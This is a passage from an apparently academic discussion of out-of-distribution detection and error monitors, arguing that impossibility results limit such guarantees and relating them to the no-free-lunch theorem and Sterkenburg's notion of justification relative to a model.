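
This is a good reason to change what monitors are designed to detect, but the impossibility results still apply. If foreign inputs belong to none of the model's categories, every answer to them is wrong, so a monitor that catches all errors must also detect those inputs. The same two domains that defeat an OOD detector then defeat the monitor. Errors on familiar inputs are easier to handle because developers can measure their rate with a labelled test sample, whatever D_in is. A safety case needs both that measurement and a claim about foreign inputs.

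### Justification relative to a model

The worry that a guarantee with an unverifiable condition justifies nothing has a parallel in supervised learning, where the no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner fails on some distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain how this is compatible with the guarantees of learning theory. A standard algorithm, such as choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the sample, needs two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class H, which they call the model. The guarantees cover the algorithm for every H of finite VC dimension, while the no-free-lunch theorem concerns the algorithm once H is fixed and shows that no choice of H is good in every situation.

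*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), by Sterkenburg, states that an algorithm can have a justification relative to a model, but no model has an absolute one. A justification relative to a model is still useful because it separates the algorithm, which can be justified mathematically, from the choice of model, which needs reasons from the subject at hand. Two engineers who disagree about a detector can then tell whether they disagree about the proof or about which foreign scans a hospital receives.

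The same reasoning applies to OOD detection if we count the domain space as part of the model, but the justification is more fragile. A poor choice of H in supervised learning shows up as a high error rate on fresh labelled data, whereas a wrong domain space in OOD detection removes the guarantee against misses entirely, and fresh familiar data do not reveal this.
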